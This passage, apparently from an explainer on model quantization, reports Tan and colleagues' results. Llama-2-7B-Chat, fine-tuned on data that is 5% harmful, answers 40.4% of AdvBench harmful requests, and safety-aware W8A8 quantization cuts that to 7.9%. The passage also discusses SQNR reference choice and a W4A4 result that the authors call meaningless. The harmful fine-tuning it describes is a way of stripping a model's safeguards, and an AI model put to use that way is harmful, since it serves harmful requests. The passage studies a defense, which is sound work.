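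In one test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that included 5% harmful examples. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 40.4% of AdvBench requests, and quantizing it to W8A8 with their method lowered this to 7.9%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 48.0% to 47.2%.

An ordinary quantizer would have approximated the fine-tuned model's activations on harmful prompts, including those that led to harmful answers. Here, a larger error relative to the fine-tuned model can make the build safer. The same build might be closer to the chat model as it was before fine-tuning, so its SQNR could be low or high depending on which model is the reference. Tan and colleagues don't report SQNR against either model.

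At W4A4, in a test with more harmful fine-tuning data, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.9%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues dismiss the apparent safety gain as meaningless because the model's replies had become less coherent.
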